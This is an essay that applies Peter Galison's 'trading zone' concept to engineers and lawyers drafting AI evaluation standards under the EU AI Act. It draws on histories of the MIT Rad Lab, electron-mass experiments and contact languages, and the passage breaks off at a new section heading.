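# Galison's trading zones as a model for engineers and lawyers drafting AI evaluation standards

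## What engineers and lawyers each accept as proof, and why they write AI standards together

An AI evaluation standard is a document that lays down how to test an AI system and, in some cases, how well the system must perform. Its wording matters both to the machine-learning researchers and engineers ("engineers") who build and test the systems and to the lawyers and officials ("drafters") who write or check the legal text that the tests serve. The two groups have different training and different ideas of what counts as proof. The historian of science Peter Galison coined the term "trading zone" for a setting in which such groups work together despite their differences, by agreeing locally on how to exchange a few objects and terms. Whether his model fits engineers and drafters depends first on how much they differ, and they differ even on what "standard" means.

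### Two meanings of "standard"

To an engineer, a standard is a technical document. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, the law on how Europe makes its standards, defines one as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A technical specification sets requirements for a product, process, service or system, such as the level of performance it must reach or the test method to use. Standards bodies adopt these documents by consensus among experts, but they differ on how much consensus is enough. According to Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has rigid voting procedures and rules for balanced representation, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, requires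 only "rough consensus".

To a lawyer, "standard" may mean something close to the opposite: a duty in deliberately open language, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Lawyers contrast this with a rule, such as "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a legal standard its content afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. The speed limit penalises a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road but not a reckless one doing 45 in fog, faults that lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. The open duty can get both drivers right, but neither can look up the answer before setting off. This matters because people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires.

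Both meanings of "standard" appear in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". "Appropriate" is a standard in the lawyers' sense. EU legislators counted on technical standards to spell out what it means in practice, so an engineers' standard has to define in advance what a lawyers' standard requires. When discussing both, "open duty" is a less confusing name for the lawyers' kind.

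### Evaluations and benchmarks

An evaluation measures what an AI system does or can do. Engineers choose a task, test data and a metric (a scoring rule), then run the system and report the score. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers share. Because its tasks and scoring rule stay fixed, anyone can compare systems' scores, often on a public leaderboard.

A test score is evidence only about what the test covered. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, and remark that practising law is different from passing the exam. They also point out that in other technical fields, an evaluation checks a product against an agreed standard. In AI the evaluations came first, and companies and officials often talk about them as if they were agreed standards. Since there is little agreement about which evaluation suits which purpose, a company can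 pick one that makes its product look good, and the companies that build the systems also design many of the evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before the evaluations, with experts on the harms in question and the people the systems affect taking part in both. They do not conclude that governments should stop relying on evaluations.

### What each side counts as proof

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and picks candidates for interview. To find out whether it works, an engineer runs it on a large number of applications for which someone has already decided the right answer, then calculates its error rate. The engineer will trust the rate more if another team gets roughly the same figure with the same data and software, and if the test applications resemble those the software will process in use. One wrong rejection proves almost nothing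 to the engineer, because every such system makes mistakes and the rate already accounts for them.

A lawyer drafting a standard thinks first of the applicant whom the software wrongly rejected, and asks whether the company owed her a duty and met it in her case. The lawyer then asks who has to prove it, a question engineers may find odd. An engineer with too little evidence can answer "we don't know yet" and run more tests, but a court has to decide the dispute in front of it, so the side with the burden of proof loses if there isn't enough evidence. The burden of proof therefore often affects who wins, even though it has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

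Legal drafters also worry about hostile readers. Keating (2022), in *On the Cult of Precision Underpinning Legalese*, quotes the traditional aim of "a degree of precision which a person reading in bad faith cannot misunderstand". Keating criticizes the style this aim produces, with its long lists and terms of art, as overblown and obscure. The worry is reasonable, though, because the other party's lawyer may read a clause looking for gaps, whereas a colleague reads a test protocol to repeat the test.

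A 2023 workshop report by Cooper and colleagues, which Abdu and Jacobs quote, describes the contrast as one of scale. Legal decisions often turn on the facts and context of one case. Machine-learning practitioners define metrics that they can apply to all or nearly all situations, based on features chosen beforehand. A metric therefore leaves out any feature that nobody thought to include, even if that feature matters most in a particular case.

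It would be easy to make too much of this. Courts hear scientific evidence all the time, and in the United States they have criteria for it that an engineer would recognise. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) ruling, a federal judge who has to decide whether to admit an expert's scientific testimony may consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method;
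- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people carry it out;
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it.

But the judge must also ask whether the method can properly be applied to the facts at issue, and passing every test only gets the testimony into court. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, says in its introduction that "a courtroom is not a scientific laboratory". The error rate is the engineer's finding, but for the court it is one reason to listen to the witness, and the court must still make its own finding about the applicant.

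### "The system is 95% accurate"

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its name, to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Engineers and lawyers would ask different questions about each word of a one-sentence declaration.

| Words in the claim | An engineer would ask | A drafter would ask |
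|---|---|---|
| "The system" | Which version, with which settings? Has anyone changed it since the test? | Who answers for it, the company that built it or the employer that uses it? Does an update make it a new system in law? |
| "is" | When did the test take place? Would a second team get the same result? | Must the claim hold on the day of sale, or for as long as anyone uses the system? Who has to prove it, and from what records? |
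| "95%" | Of how many cases, and where did they come from? How far could chance have moved the figure? Would a system that always gave the commonest answer score as well? | Is that enough, and who decided so? Was the complainant's case like the cases in the test? What can the people in the other 5% claim? |
| "accurate" | By which metric, and against whose idea of the right answer? Does the system wrongly reject people as often as it wrongly accepts them? | Does the word mean here what it means in the Act? Could a seller satisfy it with an easy test? |

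Engineers and lawyers share some of these questions, though they phrase them differently. When an engineer asks where the test cases came from and a lawyer asks whether the complainant's case resembled them, both want to know whether the figure applies to the complainant. A joint drafting group could start with these shared questions. Other questions belong to only one group, such as who is responsible for an update, which no experiment can settle, or how much chance affected the figure, which no statute can settle. In at least one place, the Act also requires more than the engineer's usual evidence. High-risk systems must perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", which a single test before sale cannot establish.

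### Why neither side can write the text alone

Drafters left to themselves produce something like Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of those three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in the same provisions. The Article also calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Neither a developer nor an inspector can derive a test from that phrase, because it leaves open which faults count and how much money the developer must spend on them. Courts would have to answer those questions one dispute at a time, after the systems were already in use.

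Lawmakers can't easily avoid this by writing a number into the law, as they do with speed limits, because speed is the same quantity for every car, while accuracy is a different quantity for a system that sorts job applications and one that reads X-rays. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, questions whether even technical standards can fix accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls instead for a layer of general requirements. The provider chooses the metric and the threshold, and the standard sets out how to choose them and what evidence must show that the choice is appropriate. Much of such a standard is therefore about justification, on which engineers and drafters differ.

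Engineers on their own would have the opposite problem. They could write a clause that anyone can test, but they would have no authority to set its threshold. Whether it is acceptable to wrongly reject five suitable applicants in a hundred depends on who those five are, how human recruiters would have treated them, and what they are legally entitled to. A test can measure the error rate, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that similar judgments come earlier, when whoever designs an evaluation chooses whose harms to count and which languages to include.

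Existing international AI standards, which were not written for the AI Act, suggest that technical competence alone is not enough to make a standard serve the law's purposes. The JRC researchers observe that these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals. The European Commission similarly found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the quality management that the Act requires, and it asked for a new standard. The mismatch is hardly ISO's fault, since its standard came out before the Act did.

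Engineers and lawyers need to write AI evaluation standards together because neither the metric nor the legal wording can be final while the other is undecided. The choice of metric changes which people bear the errors, which is a legal matter, and the legal wording affects the technical question of which tests count as evidence. If the two groups differed only over vocabulary, either could write the standard and hire a member of the other to correct the wording at the end.

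### How a standard gets legal effect

In Europe, the wording is especially important because some standards, called harmonised standards, change who has to prove what. A European standardisation organisation adopts them at the Commission's request to support an EU law that sets common requirements for products.

The European Commission sends a request that sets what the standard must cover and by when. The three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, accept or refuse it. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, which experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do no drafting. Only representatives of the national bodies may decide to adopt the finished text. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied,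 publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the Act, publication of a standard triggers the presumption of conformity. Authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this rule. The provider no longer has to persuade anyone that its accuracy is "appropriate", because an authority that disagrees has to disprove it. A threshold that engineers chose for sound measurement reasons thus decides, years later, who carries the burden of proof in a legal dispute.

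The presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the requirement. If a standard covers accuracy but not cyberattacks, the provider must show compliance on cyberattacks by other means. An annex to each published standard will map its clauses to the Act's requirements so that readers can see what is covered. The JRC researchers note that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption, so a committee that would prefer to write "consider testing" has to write "test".

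Nobody has to follow a harmonised standard. The phrase "compliance is not compulsory" in the European Union regulation applies to harmonised standards too, and a provider may meet the Act some other way, though it must then make its own case that it complies. An ordinary voluntary standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, carries no presumption of conformity under the Act. A company can show its certificate to an authority as evidence, and the authority can decide how much weight to give it. Such standards gain influence when customers write them into contracts and competitors adopt them. Occasionally a legislature or a court refers to one, which can give voluntary guidance some legal force.

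Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" without the committees, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal poorly with fundamental rights, and no reference to a standard is expected to be published soon. The Act treats this as a fallback, even though joint drafting has been slow. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, lists late standards among the reasons compliance became a heavier burden than legislators expected. By the dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the accuracy duty now applies from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for the rest.

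A committee of engineers and lawyers that tries to agree on what counts as proof before drafting might never write the first clause. It could instead leave the disagreement unresolved and look for a few things both groups can use for their own purposes, perhaps a test report or the definition of one term. Can the two groups coordinate without agreeing on proof first?

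## What a trading zone is and what it needs

Physicists have faced a version of this problem for about a century. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders go to different conferences, publish in different journals and accept different kinds of argument, yet they get results together. Galison set out to explain how in *Image and Logic*, a 1997 history of the machines that detect subatomic particles. A shortened version of the key chapter came out as *Trading Zone* (1999), and he replied to critics in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010).

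### Why theorists and experimenters should not understand each other

In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientific community works inside a paradigm, a shared framework of theory and method, and that when the paradigm changes, the meanings of words change too. Mass was one of his main examples. At low speeds a physicist can measure Newton's mass and Einstein's mass in the same way, but Kuhn insisted that they are different concepts. Nobody can restate everything a Newtonian believes about mass in Einstein's terms without leaving gaps, a problem philosophers call incommensurability.

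Kuhn also had a test for who belongs to one community. Its members agree on what the world contains, how to find out about it and which basic laws govern it, and they share journals, conferences and draft papers. Galison took this test seriously, and it caused a problem for his own work. He had argued in an earlier book that experimenters decide an effect is real on grounds that would not satisfy a theorist. He liked this picture because it explained why physics survives its revolutions. When Einstein broke with older theory in 1905, experimenters carried on with the methods they had, much as a bricklayer staggers the joints so that no crack runs through the whole wall. But by Kuhn's test, theorists and experimenters now belonged to different communities and should not have been able to talk to each other. The picture Galison had meant to show the strength of physics had become one of "fragile,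 delaminating plywood".

In the autumn of 1989, as Galison recalls in *Trading Plans* (2013), he learned from linguists at Stanford about the languages that people improvise in ports, prisons and other places of contact. Historians of science had by then learned to study practice one laboratory at a time, but they still treated a scientific theory as a whole language, like French, which outsiders must translate entirely or not at all. Improvised languages gave him an alternative. People who swap wheat for fish on a beach can work out enough shared language for the swap without translating everything else.

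### Agreeing on the exchange and nothing else

The groups in a trading zone can disagree completely about what the things they exchange mean. One of Galison's examples comes from the anthropologist Michael Taussig, who studied the southern Cauca Valley in Colombia. Black peasants there, the descendants of slaves, buy from white landowners, rent from them and work for them. Some secretly baptise money. A godparent-to-be hides a peso note in one hand while the priest baptises the baby, and the peasants believe that the note receives the baptism and the child's name. The owner later spends the note, quietly calling it by name three times, and expects it to come back and bring other notes with it. The landowner who takes it in payment for eggs sees money as neutral stuff that can accumulate into capital. The sale goes through because both accept that this note buys these eggs.

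The story shows how little two sides need to agree on to trade. It also shows a risk that Galison does not dwell on. The landowner would presumably refuse the note if he knew what the peasant expected it to do to his till. An engineer and a drafter can likewise accept a clause because each misunderstands what the other intends to do with it, and they may discover this only in court.

Galison's main example from physics is the mass of the electron, which he chose because Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had both used mass to argue the opposite. Early in the twentieth century, four theorists disagreed about what this mass was. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid charged sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the field but thought the electron flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop the flattened electron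 from blowing apart. Einstein gave up explaining matter through electricity and started from clocks and rulers.

Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields to measure their mass at right angles to their motion. All four theorists accepted that the results bore on their theories, even at speeds where Kuhn thought no common measurement was possible. Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin" when Kaufmann's figures contradicted his hypothesis, and that he must abandon it. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he analysed the data in detail, worked out predictions for the experimenters to test and designed a modified experiment.

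Feyerabend thought that scientists who saw a single experiment here must be uninterested in what their theories meant, mistaken, or translating too fast to notice. Galison rejects all three explanations. Einstein cared a great deal about what the world is like. Galison knows of no paper, published or unpublished, in which one of these theorists calculates from another's starting point, as a translator would. They also understood their differences, since Lorentz remarked that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced". Their common ground was local and consisted of the photographic plates, the copper tubes, the fields, and accepted ways of getting from these to a figure for the mass.

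### Room 4-133

The electron theorists traded by post, but in Galison's fullest case the traders sat at neighbouring desks. The Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 1940 to develop radar around the magnetron, a British device that produced microwaves of the right frequency. Its core group moved into room 4-133 and organised itself by the parts of a radar set. The modulator supplied pulses of power, the magnetron turned them into microwaves, the antenna sent these out and collected the echo, the receiver separated the echo from noise, and the indicator displayed it on a screen.

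The arrangement mixed professions. William Tuller, an electrical engineer, had a desk next to Henry Neher, a physicist who had worked on cosmic rays. William Hall, who had recorded sound for the film company Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, shared the indicator corner with a Yale physicist and a man who was both a physicist and an engineer. Theoretical physicists had no desks there at first and came in as consultants. One experimental physicist complained that seminar talks lacked detail and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". He wanted people from different specialisms to work in the same group.

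Physicists and radio engineers needed each other because neither side's methods were enough for microwaves. Radio engineers had a good theory of circuits made of wires, resistors and capacitors, but a microwave is about as long as those components, so its energy radiates away from them. The signal had to travel through hollow metal pipes and cavities instead. In principle, physicists could calculate the field inside a pipe from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, but every irregularity in the pipe created a new and very hard problem, and solving it took too long for engineers who had radar sets to finish.

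Julian Schwinger, a young theorist at the lab, began as a physicist would, by deriving rules for practical calculation from Maxwell's equations. As the war went on, he adopted an old engineering method, the equivalent circuit. To include a loudspeaker in a calculation, an engineer replaces it on paper with a few electrical components that would behave the same way from the outside, without working out how its moving parts produce sound. Schwinger did this with irregularities in microwave pipes. He kept the voltages and currents some distance away, which mattered to the design, and represented the complicated field near the irregularity by the values of the components in the equivalent circuit. Anyone who knew circuit algebra could then do the remaining calculations.

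Galison insists that this was not translation, because Schwinger's glossary matched newly calculated quantities with newly built equipment, and neither had belonged to the earlier practice of physicists or radio engineers. In his summary for a review symposium, *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), he writes that the physicists supplied the terms and the engineers supplied the grammar, meaning the rules for combining them.

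The exchange changed the physicists too. Schwinger later said that his radar work had shaped his approach to renormalisation, a method for getting finite predictions out of the quantum theory of electrons and light. He treated the processes that experiments could not reach as he had treated the inside of the pipe, summarising them in a few parameters and calculating only what experimenters could measure. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan during the war, also said that this work had mattered to his version of the theory.

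### One disputed number

The work in Room 4-133 was driven by the war and overseen by a director. Galison compares it with a case from the early 1990s in which nobody was in charge and the two sides had almost nothing in common. Mathematicians had spent decades counting the curves of each type on a particular geometric space. They had found 2,875 of the simplest type and, in 1986, 609,250 of the next. Two Norwegian mathematicians then wrote a computer program to count the third type.

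Meanwhile a group of string theorists, physicists who describe particles as tiny vibrating strings, had arrived at the same problem by a method the mathematicians could not understand. They said they could produce the third, fourth, fifth and tenth numbers within hours. Their third number was 317,206,375, while the Norwegians had 2,682,549,425.

Soon afterwards the Norwegians corrected an error in their program and also got 317,206,375. The mathematicians now knew that the physicists could easily get results that had taken mathematicians decades, and the physicists wanted to understand the strange spaces that string theory had led them to. Joint papers and conferences followed, and within a few years the two groups were discussing how to train students in both fields. Galison calls the number, at the moment the two groups clashed over it, the smallest imaginable trading zone.

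The number was a good object to share because each side could reach it independently, so either could turn out to be wrong. A threshold in an AI standard usually lacks this check. Engineers can measure whether a system reaches 95 per cent, but drafters cannot independently calculate that 95 is the right figure, so if the two groups share only such a number, one of them cannot check it.

### Jargon, pidgin and creole

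A kind of language grew up around the curve count, and Galison describes such languages with three terms from linguistics. A jargon is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin is a restricted working language with simplified grammar and no native speakers. A creole is a pidgin that has expanded until people can grow up speaking it. Biochemistry is a scientific creole, since students can now train in it from the start without first becoming biologists or chemists.

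The natural language that impressed Galison most was Police Motu. The Motu, in what is now Papua New Guinea, traded pots and sea products for game and bush products, and spoke to their trading partners in a simplified version of their own language. From the 1870s, Europeans, Chinese and other newcomers picked it up. The British enforced colonial rule with police who often were not native speakers of Motu. The police used the simplified language because it was the only one available to everybody, and they enlarged it to cover the business of government. Many of the men they arrested had high standing in their villages, and added to the language's prestige by bringing it home from prison. Colonial force did much to spread Police Motu, although it was not the colonisers' own language. It eventually served for everyday life and radio programmes.

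Galison warns that contact languages are not guaranteed to grow, although most of his examples did. Some of the pidgins that Koreans and English speakers used during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. In science, an attempt to join Newton's mechanics to physiology did not outlast the eighteenth century, and "neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build into a field after 1945, more or less disappeared. Some linguists conjecture that a pidgin lasts better when it draws on three or more languages, because no single group can then absorb it back into its own. Galison extends this idea to wartime laboratories but calls the extension speculative. If it holds, a group drafting AI evaluation standards might benefit from including a third party with its own language, such as auditors.

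A committee writing one standard would need only a small pidgin, not a creole, as long as the pidgin lasts until the people who apply the standard have learned to use it.

### Out-talk, or how specialists speak to outsiders

Specialists talk differently to outsiders than to each other, and Galison calls the way they talk to outsiders "out-talk". His example is a pair of textbooks by the physicists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell, who set out to write one book on quantum field theory, the mathematical theory behind particle physics, and ended up writing two. The first, published in 1964, was for a wider readership that included experimenters, and the second, published in 1965, was for theorists.

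The 1964 volume consists largely of procedures. To find how likely a given collision is, the reader draws diagrams, turns each part into a mathematical factor by a fixed rule, multiplies the factors, and solves the resulting integral. The book gives these rules without deriving them. Experimenters learn as a postulate, for instance, that no two electrons can occupy the same state, while the 1965 volume derives this. Even the central symbol, ψ, has a different meaning in each volume. For experimenters it describes a single particle, and for theorists it is a field that can create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. The two groups therefore disagree about what the theory describes but can agree on how to calculate the way light scatters off an electron.

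Out-talk can be as sophisticated as the language specialists use among themselves. Some of the calculations in the experimenters' volume are more elaborate than the proofs in the theorists' volume, and Bjorken and Drell suggested that the rules might outlast the theory that justified them. Experimenters also use out-talk when they report to theorists, leaving out most of the details that connect one laboratory procedure to the next.

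An AI test protocol written for a regulator would be out-talk in this sense, and so would a lawyer's checklist for engineers. Both are usable because they leave out the reasons for their rules, but this also means a reader cannot easily tell when a rule no longer applies.

### Six conditions

Galison offers the trading zone as "a set of tools, not a doctrine", and he gives no checklist. The six conditions below are reconstructed from his cases and his replies to critics. Each comes with a question that a joint drafting group could ask itself.

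| Condition | Where it comes from | Question that shows whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has stable practices of its own | Theorists and experimenters each have their own standards of argument | Would colleagues outside the committee recognise what each member treats as a good argument? |
| Both groups recognise the same object | The peso note, the curve count | If each side describes the object separately, can a third person tell that it is the same one? |
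| Both follow shared rules for handling it, beyond a word list | Equivalent circuits, diagram rules | Given a new case, do both sides get the same result without reopening the definitions? |
| Members have regular contact in one place | Room 4-133 | Can a drafter who gets stuck ask an engineer before the next draft goes out? |
| Each side has a reason to continue | The war, the separate ambitions of mathematicians and string theorists | What would each side lose if it left tomorrow? |
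| Both sides contribute to the result | Terms from physicists, grammar from engineers | Which rule or term came from each side, and what did the other side change because of it? |

Some of these conditions are better supported than others. Galison states that a trading zone requires the first, because only groups whose practices "tend to travel in packs" have anything to bridge. The condition about contact in one place has the weakest support, since the electron theorists in his own account traded by post. Anthropologists also describe silent trade, in which the parties never meet. *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin* (Zeitlyn, 2026) explains that one party leaves goods in a neutral spot, the other lays its own goods beside them, and they adjust the piles until each is content to take the other's. Daily contact probably matters most when a group has to invent its rules, as the Rad Lab did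 and drafting groups usually do, and much less once the rules exist.

The object can be a procedure. Galison describes one that Poincaré used for setting distant clocks. Clock A sends a signal at noon. If the signal takes two millionths of a second to go to clock B and back, whoever keeps B sets it to noon plus one millionth of a second when the signal arrives. French military geographers used the procedure to make maps. Poincaré used it in his physics papers to specify simultaneity and in his philosophical writing to ask what time is. Galison considers it no more engineering than physics, just as Times Square is no more on Broadway than on Seventh Avenue. Of all his examples, it is the most like a clause in a standard, because it sets out definite steps in a few words and three professions could use it for three purposes.

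Meeting all six conditions may not be enough. Galison chose cases in which the groups mostly succeeded. The historian Jeff Hughes, reviewing *Image and Logic* in the 1999 symposium, objected that it follows instruments everyone now knows were important, and the same worry applies to its trading zones. A fair test would compare them with failed attempts that met the same conditions. Galison concedes that it would be powerful to know "why" some disputes yield to a limited trading zone and others do not.

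He says this after describing a case that resembles standards work more closely than radar does. In a dispute over Florida's Everglades wetland, federal and state regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had "exploded" at some of their early meetings. According to the planning researcher Boyd Fuller, whose work Galison reports, the parties kept their incompatible values and negotiated over a limited set of recommendations on water management, without having to decide what the wetland was for.

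### Money, power and stretching the idea too far

Galison needs only one feature of trade, that people can hand something over without agreeing on what it means. Some critics dislike the word "trade" because they suspect it turns knowledge into merchandise and scientists into profit-seekers. Galison replies that trade is far older and more varied than markets. People exchange gifts that create obligations, and they pass things round a circle until someone eventually gives something back. The anthropologist Stephen Gudeman reported that peasants in one Panamanian community found buying and selling for profit almost incomprehensible. Even people who use banknotes, as in the Cauca Valley, may not think about them as an economist would.

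That seems a good enough answer about money, but it doesn't address inequality. *Gift versus Trade* (2019) still finds market connotations in the metaphor, and uses the collaboration between the physicist Michael Faraday and the philosopher William Whewell over electrolysis to show how unequal a supposed trade can be.

Galison responds to concerns about unequal power with the example of MIT's Rad Lab. Before the war, radio engineers had much less prestige than theoretical physicists, and the physicists controlled the radar programme, yet the engineers' way of calculating became part of the most prestigious theory in physics. Some linguists argue that when unequal groups build a contact language, the weaker group often supplies the syntax and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that this happened at the Rad Lab. If he is right, the words in a jointly drafted text are a poor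 guide to who shaped it. A standard full of engineering terms might still depend on a lawyer's rules about who must prove what, or the reverse.

The Rad Lab is only one case, though, and a favourable one. The engineers had bargaining power because the physicists could not build radar sets without them. Lower-status members of a drafting group may be easier to replace.

The criticism that the term is used too widely is stronger. Galison describes writers applying the trading zone to parking spaces in Naples and the renovation of façades in Sicily. Shibarshina (2019) applies it to universities and their students, and Zeitlyn to the traditional religion of the Mambila people in Cameroon. If every meeting of unlike people is a trading zone, the term explains nothing. Galison answers that it applies only where each side has a distinct and fairly stable set of practices. For example, nobody could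 usefully divide the physicists of Galileo's time into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, and the Victorian physicist William Thomson did not clearly belong to any one group. But Galison has been reluctant to enforce this limit. Writing about the urban planners who had borrowed his idea, he said it would violate the spirit of the enterprise for him to adjudicate.

Under this limit, a drafting committee made up entirely of compliance consultants who had each worked as both engineer and lawyer might have many disagreements, but it would not need a trading zone.

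### Where a trading zone stops being one

Galison identifies three limiting cases, and a drafting group could drift into any of them. In one of them, the groups share an object but no rules for combining it with anything else. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Their example was a collection of Californian plants and animals that amateurs gathered and professionals in different fields used in different ways. The collection never became a field of its own. A drafting group reaches this point when it agrees on a glossary, or on a form for reporting test results, and stops there without agreeing on what follows from a bad result.

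Domination is another limit. Galison imagines a laboratory that sets itself up like a colonial outpost and refuses all local materials, equipment and staff. He doubts that such a complete gap ever exists, because even slaveholding societies changed profoundly through contact with the people they enslaved. A text can come closer to a complete gap than a society can. If one side writes every clause and the other only corrects the punctuation, the text is one-sided, however many lawyers and engineers are on the attendance list.

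The remaining case is out-talk with no partner, in which people simplify their work for outsiders but no outsider is there to push back. Galison links this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls interactional expertise, fluency in a specialism's language without the ability to practise it. If an engineer writes a plain summary of a test for lawyers but never sees a lawyer try to use it, the summary is out-talk of this kind, and no exchange has taken place even if the summary is excellent.

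### How well the analogy holds

Galison took his model from anthropology, and some readers think it fits science poorly. In *Universities as Social Background in "Trading Zone" Creation*, Maslanov (2019) argues that if two trading tribes share a history, a material culture and practices, they can hardly differ much, so they do not need a special theory. If they share none of these, they do not resemble scientists who take part in common research. He proposes that scientists understand each other because they share a habitus, a set of learned dispositions, which they acquire at university. In the 1999 symposium, the philosopher Alan Chalmers objected that traders in a market have no common aim, whereas particle physicists surely think they are contributing to one enterprise. Hughes found the metaphor of pidgins and creoles "overstretched", though he thought the trading zone itself was a very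 useful tool.

Zeitlyn, an anthropologist, is more sympathetic. Silent trade shows that people can coordinate with very little in common, though he accepts that they must at least share the idea of exchange. That weakens one half of Maslanov's dilemma, since strangers do manage to trade, but it does not answer Chalmers's point about common aims.

Engineers and drafters have more in common than the tribes in Galison's analogy, and they share a task, since the committee must produce one text. Most of them have been to university, but they learned different things there about what counts as an argument, and they have less in common than a physicist and a radio engineer who both knew the same algebra. The analogy with strangers who trade may therefore suit them better than it suited physics. But Galison's best evidence of success comes from physics, where the two sides could find out together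 that something had gone wrong. At MIT, physicists and engineers could both see whether a radar set detected an aircraft, and the Norwegian mathematicians could correct their program and run it again. A drafting group may learn whether a clause works only when an authority or a court applies it, perhaps years after the committee has turned to other work.

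## Deciding how the two groups will work together

A drafting group may wait years to find out whether a clause works, so it cannot rely on trial and error. Whoever sets up the group needs to think early about how its engineers and drafters will divide the work. Galison's best cases end in a common language, but many groups cooperate without developing one. Collins, Evans and Gorman describe these other ways of cooperating in *Trading zones revisited* (2017), which builds on a scheme they first published in 2007.

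### Four kinds of trading zone

Collins and colleagues classify trading zones by whether the groups cooperate willingly or are coerced, and by whether they end up as one culture or remain two.

| | Two cultures remain | One culture results |
|---|---|---|
| **The groups cooperate** | Fractionated: naturalists and zoologists who use one collection of specimens | Inter-language: biochemistry |
| **Someone coerces them** | Enforced: the slaves who rowed Roman galleys | Subversive: Microsoft's Windows operating system |

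Galison's creoles develop in the inter-language zone. In a fractionated zone, each group keeps its own way of working and shares only a fraction of it, which may be an object that both groups use or a language that some people on one side learn from the other.

In an enforced zone, the powerful group keeps its expertise to itself and takes no interest in anyone else's. A galley slave learned enough of his masters' language to follow simple orders, and he could pull on his oar without knowing he was moving a ship. A subversive zone also ends with one side in control, but nobody has to give an order. One group's way of doing things spreads until using anything else becomes awkward, as happened with Windows and VHS cassettes.

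For a joint drafting group, the subversive zone is probably the more likely danger, because few lawyers would let engineers order them about. But if every meeting opens with a page of test results, the lawyers may gradually start to argue in error rates because those arguments get answered. The text can then become one-sided even though everyone feels consulted.

### Ambassadors, recruits and contractors

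In 2007, Collins, Evans and Gorman assumed that if a group relied on a learned language, all its members would need to learn it. They later noticed that physicists searching for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, managed with less effort. The physicists wanted astronomers to point telescopes at the source of any possible signal, so the two groups had to agree on when to send alerts. The physicists sent a few members, whom Collins and colleagues call ambassadors, to spend time among astronomers and learn how they thought. An ambassador represents the other group's thinking at home without trying to translate all of it. In a December 2016 email about the alerts, one member of the search agreed with colleagues that the astronomers "would prefer we send out more triggers than less".

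Referred experts, by contrast, train in one field and then join another, as some astrophysicists did when they joined the gravitational-wave search. Neither role need be permanent. Astronomers used to complain that LIGO, the main detector, should not be called an observatory because it was a physics experiment. Once it had detected gravitational waves, the fields began to merge and had less need of go-betweens.

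A group can also work with much less contact if it orders a specified deliverable, such as a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given spot. The installer need not know that a gravitational-wave detector stands nearby, or that physicists will use the readings to discard data spoiled by ground tremors. Collins and colleagues put such contracts in the enforced category with the galley slaves. They admit that the analogy is brutal, since contractors get paid, but neither the rower nor the installer has to understand what the work is for. In a multidisciplinary project, many groups each supply a piece like this. Collins and colleagues are pessimistic about these projects because the manager would need to be fluent in every field to fit the pieces together.

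Contracting for a deliverable worked badly for Collins and Evans's research group at Cardiff University, which hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments. The group expected the firm to adjust the program as the firm came to understand the research, but the firm did what the contract specified and charged extra for anything else. Since researchers can't specify everything in advance, the group eventually hired its own programmer, who joined the team. This is only one contract, and the firm might describe it differently, but Collins and colleagues seem right to conclude that a group should bring an expert onto its team if it can't say at the outset exactly what it needs from them.

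### Talking like an engineer without being one

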